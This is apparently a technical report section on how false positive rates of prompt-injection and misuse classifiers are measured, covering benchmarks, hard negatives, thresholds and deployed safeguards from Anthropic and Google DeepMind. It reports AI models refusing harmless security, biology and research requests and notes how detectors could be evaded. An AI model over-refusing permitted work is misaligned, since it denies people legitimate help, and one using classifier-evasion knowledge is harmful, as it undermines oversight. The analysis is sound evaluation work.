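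Most of the hard negatives in PIDS-Bench are 872 prompts that Shire and Kim selected by subject from public collections. Real users and volunteers wrote them, so some are easy, but others are difficult prompts that a test designer probably wouldn't have thought to write.

All these methods assume that each prompt is either harmless or harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, add a borderline class. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 prompts labeled benign, borderline or harmful, plus more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. They want a detector to flag few benign prompts, most harmful ones and a moderate share of borderline ones. A borderline class keeps arguable cases from counting as errors, but it makes the benign class easier to classify, much as discarding disputed prompts does.

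### Recent scores on XSTest

Several guards now flag few of XSTest's safe prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces ARBITER, a guard trained to generate a short argument that a prompt is safe, then one that it is unsafe, and compare the two before deciding. They tested it on XSTest and listed another team's results for five other guards. They give an FPR only for ARBITER, but the other rates can be calculated from each guard's precision and recall if the other team used all 450 prompts.

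| Guard | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| RLShield (Llama 2) | 96.5% | 11.6% |
| GradSafe | 93.5% | 9.6% |
| RLShield (Llama 3.1) | 91.0% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77.5% | 6.8% |

On XSTest, ARBITER has the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but not the lowest false positive rate. It flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8, a difference too small to rank them. XSTest can still identify a guard that reacts to single words, but it has too few prompts to distinguish between guards that mostly avoid this mistake.

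A low FPR on XSTest also doesn't guarantee a low FPR on other datasets. The same version of ARBITER flagged 38% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, a general dataset for content moderation. Differences in labeling may be part of the reason. This version was trained on WildGuardMix, and a version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged only 13% of the same prompts. OR-Bench can also be much harder than XSTest. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, WildGuard flagged 78% of the hard prompts from OR-Bench.

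### The same detectors on two kinds of hard negative

PIDS-Bench is especially useful because it contains hard negatives from two kinds of source, which Shire and Kim report separately. Of the 872 prompts from public collections, 664 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of chatbot conversations), 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. Shire and Kim wrote the other 600 for the benchmark, 75 in each of eight families such as security education, attack analysis and harmless role-play. These prompts had to look like injections without trying to manipulate a model.

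To check the labels, the first author reviewed 200 of the 1,472 prompts and judged 197 of them benign. A second annotator then labelled the same 200 without seeing the first author's labels or any detector's output. The two agreed on whether the prompt was benign in all but one case, a text in which a content moderation system refuses a request. Both annotators worked on the project, and Shire and Kim leave an outside audit to future work.

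They trained three detectors on the same data, which did not include the hard negatives. The simplest, TF-IDF, is a logistic regression on words and word pairs. DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3-FT are fine-tuned language models, and their figures are averages over five training runs. The table gives FPRs at a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Ordinary test prompts | External hard negatives | Authored hard negatives |
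|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

An evaluator would prefer DeBERTa-v3-FT to TF-IDF after testing only on the external prompts, but would prefer TF-IDF after testing only on the authored ones. On all 1,472 prompts, DeBERTa-v3-FT has a slightly lower FPR (38% against 41%). Authored prompts make up 41% of the set, and if they made up more than about half, TF-IDF would have the lower rate.

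Two off-the-shelf detectors differ even more. At its default setting, an injection detector from ProtectAI flagged 8% of the external prompts and 41% of the authored ones. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small general safety classifier, flagged 24% of the external prompts and 10% of the authored ones. You can't tell from these rates alone which detector is better, because ProtectAI's caught 86% of the attacks in the ordinary test and Llama Guard caught 42%. Neither kind of hard negative is consistently more difficult. Of the seven detectors that Shire and Kim tested, three had a clearly higher FPR on the external prompts, three on the authored prompts, and DistilBERT's two rates were about the same.

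Vocabulary explains some of the false alarms. Shire and Kim also tried hand-written rules that look for phrases typical of injections. The rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test and flagged none of its harmless prompts, but they flagged 23% of the hard negatives. TF-IDF gives heavy weight to words such as "disregard", "system" and "tool", which many people use innocently. About 23% of the external prompts contain terms associated with overriding instructions, and 39% contain terms for systems, tools or context. TF-IDF gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking.

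### Why a different threshold doesn't help

A high FPR at a threshold of 0.5 might only mean that 0.5 is the wrong threshold, so Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1. At each one, they computed the F1 score on the ordinary test and the FPR on the external hard negatives. They looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10%, which they consider lenient.

None of the three detectors had such a threshold in any training run. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest FPR on external prompts averaged 23% for DeBERTa-v3-FT and 28% for DistilBERT, and was 24% for TF-IDF. The lowest FPR in any single run was 12%, from DistilBERT.

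In one run of DeBERTa-v3-FT, 63% of the hard negatives scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Only about 5% scored in between, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would remove very few false alarms. A threshold high enough to remove most of them would also let many attacks through.

The same pattern appeared when Shire and Kim chose the threshold with the best F1 for each run on a separate validation set. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across the five runs of DeBERTa-v3-FT, but the average FPR on the external prompts was 33%, close to the 31% at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

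Recalibrating the scores can't solve the problem either. Shire and Kim roughly halved the calibration error by rescaling the scores to match the observed frequency of attacks more closely. But the rescaling kept the inputs in the same order, so it could not change the AUROC or make any new combination of TPR and FPR achievable.

The F1 requirement of 0.95 is somewhat arbitrary. F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test set, which is 53% here and would be far lower in most products. An operator who could accept more missed attacks would have more thresholds to choose from. The sweep shows that these detectors can't combine strong performance on this test with few false alarms on these prompts, but some operators might still find them usable.

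### What 419 extra training prompts changed

Shire and Kim next added 419 hard negatives (curated harmless prompts that use the language of security) to the training data and retrained both language models. None of these prompts appeared in the test sets.

| | Authored, before | Authored, after | External, before | External, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
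| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |

False alarms almost disappeared on the authored prompts but hardly changed on the external prompts. DistilBERT's drop from 46% to 39% could be chance, because the change varied a lot from run to run. F1 stayed the same on the ordinary test but fell slightly on prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming, from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa-v3-FT.

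The difference probably arises because the added prompts resemble the authored ones. The models learned that this kind of text is harmless, but did not learn a general way to tell a discussion of an attack from an attack. A lack of examples is a less likely explanation, because Shire and Kim also trained with 100, 200 and 300 added prompts, and the FPR on external prompts did not fall as the number grew.

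One possible cause of the remaining false alarms on the external prompts was wording that sounds like a command to a model, such as "act as a" or "imagine you are". Before the extra training, DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 59% of the external prompts with such wording and 25% of those without it. The rates also differed within a single part of LMSYS, at 63% and 38%, so the gap isn't just a difference between collections.

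DeBERTa-v3-FT also flagged prompts from some sources more often than others: 37% of the LMSYS prompts, 18% of the OpenAssistant prompts and 5% of the Dolly prompts. The difference between LMSYS and the other sources remained when Shire and Kim controlled for command-like wording, though source had a smaller effect than wording. One possible reason for the difference is that the harmless training data included paraphrases of other OpenAssistant and Dolly prompts, but nothing from LMSYS.

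Adding hard negatives from the external collections to the training data, or retraining with one collection left out at a time, would directly test whether hard negatives can fix the external false alarms. Shire and Kim did neither, so the failure of the 419 prompts doesn't rule that out. It does show that a test can mislead when its hard negatives come from the same process as the ones in training. If the team had tested only on the authored prompts, it would have measured an FPR of 0.1% and concluded that it had solved the problem.

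### Prompts chosen because a model got them wrong

Keeping only the prompts that an existing model gets wrong is a quick way to make a test harder, but it penalises that model. Suppose guards A, B and C each flag 10% of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an evaluator keeps only the 1,000 that A flagged. On the new set, A has an FPR of 100%. B comes from the same base model as A and makes many of the same mistakes, so it might flag 600, for an FPR of 60%. C is unrelated and might flag 150, for an FPR of 15%. C now looks far better than the others, even though all three had the same FPR on the original prompts.

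The set also exaggerates later improvements to A. If the developers retrained A without improving it, the new version would make somewhat different mistakes, so its FPR on this set would still fall below 100%.

Selecting prompts by a model's errors also raises the share that are mislabelled. Suppose that 0.5% of the supposedly harmless prompts are harmful, and that the selecting model flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. About 4.3% of the flagged prompts are then harmful, almost nine times the original share. A guard that correctly flags these harmful prompts gets a worse score, because they are counted as false positives.

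Selecting prompts with several unrelated models, as OR-Bench did for its hard subset, keeps any single model from bearing the whole penalty. However, prompts that many models refuse may be especially likely to include some that deserve refusal, so human checks matter more for such a set than for an unfiltered one. Selecting prompts by one's own classifier's errors is still a good way to find where it fails, as long as nobody uses the result to rank it against other classifiers.

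A model that helps to label a test set may have an advantage when it is evaluated on that set. In BELLS, GPT-4 sorted the prompts first, and two experts reviewed the results, focusing on the borderline and harmful prompts. GPT-4 then achieved the highest overall score of the eleven systems in the main comparison, with an FPR of 1.5%. Mariaccia and colleagues kept a separate set for evaluating GPT-4 to prevent leakage. But if GPT-4's classifications helped to determine which prompts were labelled benign, it should rarely flag those prompts as harmful. Helping with the labels can't be the only explanation for a low FPR, because DeepSeek V3's was even lower, at 0.7%.

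### Does synthetic text give itself away?

Prompts written by a language model tend to be tidy, explicit and similar to one another. If only the negatives have this style, a classifier can separate them from the positives without judging harm. If both have it, the test may be easier than real traffic. In the ordinary PIDS-Bench test, DeBERTa-v3-FT had an F1 of 0.997 on prompts that a language model produced from templates and 0.983 on prompts from real sources.

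Astroware takes several precautions against this. It gives the language model real prompts to imitate in tone and length, and corrects for the model's tendency to write too much. The model writes each harmful prompt and its harmless twin in response to the same request, so both should have the same style. Astroware also applies the same disguises, such as role-play or a block of code, to harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise doesn't reveal the label.

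These measures are sensible, but *HaloGuard 1.0* contains no experiment that isolates their effect. They may also leave other clues, since the instructions for each mirror name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar references. If these names appear mainly in the harmless prompts, a classifier could learn to treat any prompt that mentions a statute as safe, and an attacker could evade it by adding one.

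Real prompts don't have the style of a language model, but they can also have traits specific to their source. Shire and Kim trained a classifier to tell their three external collections apart. It was right 79% of the time, not much better than the 76% it would have got by always guessing LMSYS. The collections are therefore fairly similar in wording, but DeBERTa-v3-FT still had very different FPRs on them. A mixture of real sources is safer than one source, but it won't necessarily represent the users of a particular product.

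### When people disagree about the label

In the PIDS-Bench audit, the two annotators disagreed more about whether hard negatives were security-adjacent than about whether they were benign. They agreed on 75.5% of the prompts for the first question and 99.5% for the second. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for the first and 0.85 for the second.

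The FPR depends only on the "benign" label, so the disagreement about "security-adjacent" does not undermine it. Even if 3% of the prompts were harmful, about the upper end of the audit's confidence interval for the error rate, that could not explain an FPR of 31%. The agreement may be higher than it would be for other kinds of misuse, because the text of a prompt usually shows whether it tries to override a model's instructions. Whether a question about poisons is harmful may depend on who is asking.

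Astroware found much more disagreement with the labels in general safety benchmarks. It reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard's verdict differed from the benchmark's label, and decided that the label was wrong in 51% of them. It rejected 77% of the harmful labels on prompts the guard had passed, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", but only 3% of the harmless labels on prompts the guard had flagged. The corrections reduced the smaller HaloGuard model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, but its FPR only from 4.3% to 3.2%.

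Astroware judged its own product by its own policy, and it reviewed only the cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so errors they shared stayed in the results. Still, the review suggests that mislabelled harmless prompts can distort a benchmark's positives more than its negatives.

Low detection rates can also mean that a label is disputed. In BELLS, GPT-4 flagged 97% of the harassment prompts and all of those about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only 30% of those seeking expert advice. The other general-purpose models flagged between 3% and 30% of the expert advice prompts. These low rates probably reflect a different standard of harm rather than a failure to recognise requests for advice. Evaluators can put such prompts in a borderline class, or report results under more than one policy so that readers can see whether the ranking of the classifiers depends on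 the disputed labels.

### When test prompts become training data

Developers look for hard negatives to train on, and public test sets are an obvious source. Astroware's list of training sources includes 9,928 safe and 11,035 unsafe records under the name XSTest. The original has 450 prompts, so most of the records must be variants. Astroware does not use XSTest among the seven benchmarks on which it compares HaloGuard with other guards, but other developers may both train and test on it. A guard could then have a low FPR on XSTest because it was trained on its prompts.

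Shire and Kim published their test files with checksums, so others can confirm that they are using the same prompts, but not that a new detector was not trained on them. Licence terms provide some accidental protection against such training, because the public files omit the text of the LMSYS prompts, although anyone with a licensed copy of the collection can restore it.

Keeping the exact prompts out of training isn't enough, however. Adding 419 training prompts, none of which was in the test set, cut DeBERTa-v3-FT's FPR on the authored prompts from 48% to 0.1%. Once developers can generate prompts in the style of a public test, a good score on it is no longer strong evidence of performance on other kinds of hard negatives.

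### From a stress test to a deployment

PIDS-Bench is a stress set, meaning that its prompts are deliberately difficult. To turn the FPR of 31% on the external prompts into a rate for all harmless traffic, an operator needs to know what share of that traffic would match Shire and Kim's topic filter. With $w$ for this share, the rule for mixing strata gives

$$\text{deployment FPR} = (1-w)\cdot 1.2\% + w\cdot 31.4\%$$

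for DeBERTa-v3-FT. If 1% of harmless prompts matched, the FPR would be about 1.5%, and if 10% matched, it would be about 4.2%. The matching prompts would cause half of all false alarms at a share of only 3.7%. A general chatbot might well be below that level and a support tool for security engineers far above it.

The formula also assumes that both test rates apply to the operator's own traffic. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the ordinary prompts in PIDS-Bench, so the 1.2% rate may not hold for real ones. The rate for hard negatives is even less certain, since it ranges from 5% on Dolly to 37% on LMSYS. If hard negatives made up 10% of traffic, the deployment FPR would be 1.6% at the Dolly rate and 4.8% at the LMSYS rate.

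How a test set was collected determines whether operators can measure $w$. They can run a topic filter over real traffic and count the matches. They can't get such a count from the authored prompts, whose eight families are equal in size only by design, or from XSTest, NotInject and Astroware's mirrors, which don't come with a rule for recognising similar prompts in a log. The error rates on these sets can reveal a weakness, but converting them requires defining the group and estimating its share.

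People could count such prompts by reading a sample of the traffic, but the count would depend on their definition. In the PIDS-Bench audit, the first annotator considered 129 of the 200 prompts security-adjacent. The agreement figures imply that the second annotator chose about 85. If two reviewers differed by this much on real traffic, one would get a value of $w$ about 50% higher than the other's, and therefore an estimate of false alarms from hard negatives about 50% higher too.

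## False alarms in deployed systems

A company that runs an AI system can run the classifier on its own traffic, so it doesn't have to guess what share of that traffic resembles a stress set. Anthropic did this for *Constitutional Classifiers* and also tried the same system on chemistry questions, so readers can compare its false alarms across several populations.

### Everyday conversations and chemistry questions

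The system uses two fine-tuned language models to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One reads the user's input, the other reads the answer as the model writes it, and both look for help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's researchers ran it on four kinds of input:

| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% added refusals |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% added refusals |
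| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% FPR |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% FPR |

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. MMLU and GPQA are sets of multiple-choice questions that researchers use to test what language models know. The chemistry questions in MMLU are at high-school and college level, while those in GPQA are at graduate level.

The GPQA questions are all about chemistry, unlike most Claude.ai conversations, and many discuss reactions in as much technical detail as a request for help with a synthesis would. Anthropic's researchers think the classifiers don't understand difficult chemistry well enough to distinguish the questions from such requests. At the same robustness to attacks, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the questions.

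The 26% figure is useful for finding this weakness, but few users send a chatbot graduate exam questions. The WildChat figure is probably closer to what people who ask about chemistry would experience. To get it, the researchers had a language model pick out chemistry conversations, then sampled 500 with a single user message and 500 with several. Claude alone refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on Claude.ai. Since the language model selected conversations by topic, some of the blocked ones may have been real misuse.

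This difference barely affects the average over all users. If 1% of Claude.ai conversations were about chemistry and had the WildChat rate, they would contribute 0.034 percentage points to the 0.38%. The average is also imprecise, because 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

### Why a refusal rate is not a false-positive rate

The exam questions are harmless, so the share the system flags is a false positive rate. Nobody labelled the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so some of the 19 extra refusals may have been correct. As the contamination formula implies, the flag rate on unlabelled traffic combines false alarms with correctly flagged misuse.

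When a classifier flags far more traffic than could plausibly be misuse, its flag rate is close to its false positive rate (FPR). An early prototype of Anthropic's system, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and almost all of those refusals must have been false alarms. The flag rate becomes a worse guide to the FPR as false alarms become rarer. If a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic and catches 90% of misuse, its FPR is about 0.041% when 1 request in 10,000 is misuse, but about 0.014% when 4 in 10,000 are.

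Added refusals leave out conversations that both the classifier and the model would have refused. On the WildChat chemistry conversations, the classifiers' flag rate could have been anywhere from 3.4% to 7.0%. An operator needs the added refusals to know how much worse the product has become for users, while someone comparing two classifiers that guard different models needs the flag rate.

Whether a refusal is an error also depends on the policy. Attackers can hide a harmful request in a code, so Anthropic's researchers trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model. Their instructions to the classifier cover such attempts whatever the coded message contains. A user who teaches Claude a cipher for a puzzle would consider the refusal a false alarm, but under the policy it is a correct detection.

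### Four systems on live traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers compare four later systems, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
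| Linear probe, then the probe and a classifier combined | 0.050% |

An appendix describes these as refusal rates from the first week after deployment. For the last system, the main text instead describes a month of shadow deployment, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores real traffic but does not block anything.

The table can't show which system has the lowest FPR. The systems ran at different times and, at least in the attack tests, guarded different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first, Claude Opus 4 for the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last. People may use these models for different work, so the gap between 0.036% and 0.050% could come from the users rather than the classifiers.

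The first two rows show how much refusal rates can change between a public benign set and live traffic. The researchers had set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic, one refused almost twice as much as the other. When they set a linear probe and two separate classifiers to the same WildChat refusal rate, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

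They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but most of that gap may not reflect better classifiers. The new team's own version of the earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073%. The two papers' rates also can't be compared directly, because the 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.5% of ten-query conversations would contain a refusal. Refusals probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the real figure lower.

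In the last system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which refuses only about 1 in 110 of these exchanges. Most of the probe's alarms are presumably false, but users don't see them, though they do use computing time. So a reader comparing published false alarm rates has to check which stage each rate describes.

### Gemini's cyber-misuse probes

Google DeepMind's evaluation of its cyberattack probes separates the kinds of harmless input that a single refusal rate combines. Kramár and colleagues tested short programming requests, short hard negatives, multi-turn hard negatives and long inputs. The multi-turn hard negatives are synthetic conversations about security that seem to be heading towards an attack but never turn malicious. The long inputs are users' programming requests with whole code repositories added before or after them, and they average more than 900,000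 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The table gives the FPR on each benign set for two prompted language models and four probes. The last column gives the share of attacks missed when they were hidden in a similarly long input.

| Classifier | Short programming | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Long programming | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
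| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 13.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% | 0.0% |

The MultiMax probe looks acceptable on every set except the long programming requests, where it flags 82%. It takes the highest token score under each of 20 scoring rules and adds them up. It probably fails on the long requests because a prompt with 900,000 tokens gives each rule many more chances to produce a high score by accident. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long inputs, but it also missed 88% of the long attacks, so it rarely flagged anything at that length.

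Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on validation data that contained only short harmless prompts and short attacks. None of these harmless prompts involved programming, while those in the test were all programming requests. The team did this to see how the probes would handle inputs unlike those used to set them up. They also avoided training on long inputs because it raised the cost of training 22-fold. Including long inputs when choosing the threshold might have reduced the MultiMax probe's false alarms but made it miss more attacks.

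The team chose the threshold by minimising the same kind of weighted error that it used to compare classifiers. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Since the validation data had no hard negatives, the weight of 2 affected only the final comparison of classifiers.

The 25-to-1 ratio between ordinary prompts and hard negatives applies to error rates, not individual false alarms. If hard negatives made up about 4% of harmless traffic, every false alarm would count equally, because there would be 25 ordinary prompts for each hard negative. If hard negatives made up only 0.1%, a false alarm on a hard negative would count about 40 times as much as one on an ordinary prompt. So the same weights could make a false alarm on a security professional's prompt count for more or less than one on an ordinary prompt, depending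 on how many security professionals use the product.

The hard-negative sets are also small. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 149 short requests and 61 conversations. If those are the sizes, the selected probe's 11.5% false-alarm rate on multi-turn hard negatives comes from seven conversations, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 22%.

Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini, but the table does not record false alarms among Gemini's users. Security experts curated the short hard negatives, the multi-turn ones are synthetic, and the long inputs are user requests that the team extended. The set of short prompts includes samples of user traffic along with other data.

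### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 harmless security prompts available to Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The prompts were written under pressure at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because every prompt came from a defender, the researchers could treat every refusal as a mistake.

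They measured refusals by the chat models themselves, without a separate misuse classifier. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Overall, the models refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude had the highest rate, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%. The rate also varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
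| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The team searched the answers for typical phrases and counted as "refused" any explicit refusal, suggestion to consult a professional, or answer too vague to act on. In Scale's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) calls the 12.2% outright refusals and writes that the rate would be higher with vague answers included. The paper's definition is more detailed, and under it some of the 291 refused prompts did get an answer, though not a useful one.

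The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call such vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. However, the rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained any of the listed words, so about seven in eight refusals must have been of prompts without them. The team's own analysis suggests that refusals depended on something broader than keywords. A classifier that used numerical representations of the prompts' meaning predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.572 for one that used only the listed words and statements of authorisation.

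Students who said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). These students may have asked for riskier things, so the researchers also rewrote prompts to remove the statement, and the rate fell to 13.7%. They describe the rewritten prompts as ones the models had refused. If they resubmitted only those, the rate could not have risen, and part of the fall may be due to models answering differently on a second attempt. Prompts with both an alarming word and a statement of authorisation were refused 50% of the time, but that figure seems to come from only about ten prompts.

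The competition gives the study unusually reliable labels, but some refusals may still be reasonable, because an attacker could send the same words and a model that sees one message can't check who sent it. The 12.2% figure is also specific to students in a contest. It would be a poor estimate for professional security teams, whose questions may differ, and a far worse one for chatbot users in general.

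### A nuclear classifier meets the news

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency supplied a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic then generated test prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's verdicts matched the intended labels. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, which were synthetic to protect users' privacy.

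On this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic took this result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The test could not support such a strong conclusion. Anthropic also reports an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the 300 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true FPR of 3.6% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of 80 harmless prompts. The result may also be optimistic because Anthropic refined the classifier after the NNSA's feedback and repeated the process, and because Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the synthetic prompts as material for both training and testing.

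When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these false alarms with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise that the conversations were about current events.

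More synthetic prompts of the same kind probably would not have revealed this problem. Anthropic observes that its test prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas real conversations often fall in between. The mix of real conversations also changes with events, so an evaluator could have included questions about nuclear policy without knowing how many users would ask about a particular crisis, or in what words.

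Anthropic considers the classifier effective on live traffic. Part of its evidence is that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This shows that the classifier can detect misuse outside the synthetic test, but the announcement gives no false alarm rate for live traffic to compare with the rate of zero on the synthetic test.

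### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Users sometimes provide the first public evidence of false alarms. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Security researchers had made similar complaints after earlier releases. Anthropic had warned that it had set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

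Many of the complaints concerned biology. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a biology request as risky, the system falls back to a less capable model. Silicon Canals reported that this happened when users asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that can cause disease). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said it was working on the problem and that approved biologists could apply for access to Claude Mythos 5, a version without these restrictions.

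Such complaints can show that a type of false alarm exists. A question about prions is plainly harmless, and other people can send the same question to see whether it triggers the fallback. Complaints can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people who get a normal answer have no reason to post about it. The 5% figure doesn't show how common false alarms were either, because it includes every session in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly. It is also an average over all sessions, and the rate among biologists could be much higher.

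In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic expected the biggest difference on everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. A cut this large suggests that many of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary, at least in Anthropic's view. The fall in the FPR can differ from 85%, because some fallbacks are correct. If 90 of every 100 fallbacks had been false alarms and the update kept all ten correct ones, 5 false alarms would remain, a fall of 94%. If it kept only five correct ones, 10 false alarms would remain, a fall of 89%, and the safeguards would catch half as much misuse as before. Fallback counts alone can't distinguish these outcomes.

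Users can also complain only about interventions they notice. Fable 5 originally had safeguards that made it less helpful with advanced language model development without notifying the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and promised to make these interventions visible. While they were invisible, a user who received a weak answer could not have known whether a safeguard or the model's own limitations caused it.

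### What live traffic leaves unknown

A company can estimate the FPR reasonably well by reviewing only flagged traffic. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the FPR is approximately the flag rate multiplied by the share of flagged queries that are harmless. If a classifier flags 0.05% of queries and reviewers judge 80% of a random sample of those to be harmless, the FPR is about 0.04%. The estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement, and requests such as the students' questions about malware can be hard to judge without knowing who sent them.

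The TPR is much harder to estimate, because reviewers have to find the misuse that the classifier missed. If 1 query in 10,000 is misuse and the classifier misses 10% of it, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged queries to find one miss. Companies therefore rarely label random samples of unflagged traffic, and without those labels they can't calculate an AUROC for live traffic either. They usually take their positives from hired attackers or synthetic data, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did.

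Blocking also changes what users send. A defender whose question about an exploit is refused may send it five times in different words, which turns one harmless task into several refusals. Another may learn to avoid the word that triggered the refusal, or stop asking. This lowers the refusal rate even though the classifier hasn't improved. A refusal rate measured in the first week may miss much of this adjustment. Shadow deployment avoids the problem as long as no other safeguard is blocking users, but it can't show how they would react to being blocked. Campbell and colleagues add that an automated security agent may be unable to rephrase, so a single refusal could leave a task undone without anyone noticing.

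Outsiders can check very little of this. They can't draw their own sample of Claude.ai conversations, relabel Google's hard negatives or count the news conversations that the nuclear classifier flagged. They can send public questions to a product and record which ones it blocks, which gives an FPR for those questions but not how common such questions are in the product's traffic. Even that is difficult for the nuclear classifier, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the NNSA's warning signs, so an outsider can't tell whether a flag in a borderline case is a mistake or follows the policy.

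## How to build a benign reference set

People who evaluate misuse classifiers disagree about where the harmless inputs should come from. Some prefer a random sample of real traffic, some hard negatives, and others a fixed public set that every developer uses.

### The case for each source

A random sample of traffic lets the operator estimate how often the classifier will flag users' harmless requests. If it flags 20 of 10,000 randomly drawn harmless requests, the operator can expect it to flag about 0.2% of the others. The operator also doesn't have to decide which requests are difficult. The sample may contain kinds of input that no test designer would have thought of, such as the news conversations that Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged. Because the requests are drawn at random, nobody can improve the result by leaving out awkward ones.

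The argument for hard negatives is that a classifier can score well on a random sample of harmless requests without detecting misuse. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are about computer security, and a model flags every request about security and nothing else. Its AUROC for cyberattack requests is 0.995, although it gives a student's security question the same score as an attacker's. In deployment it would flag every security question from professionals, but these are too small a share of the random sample to lower the AUROC much.

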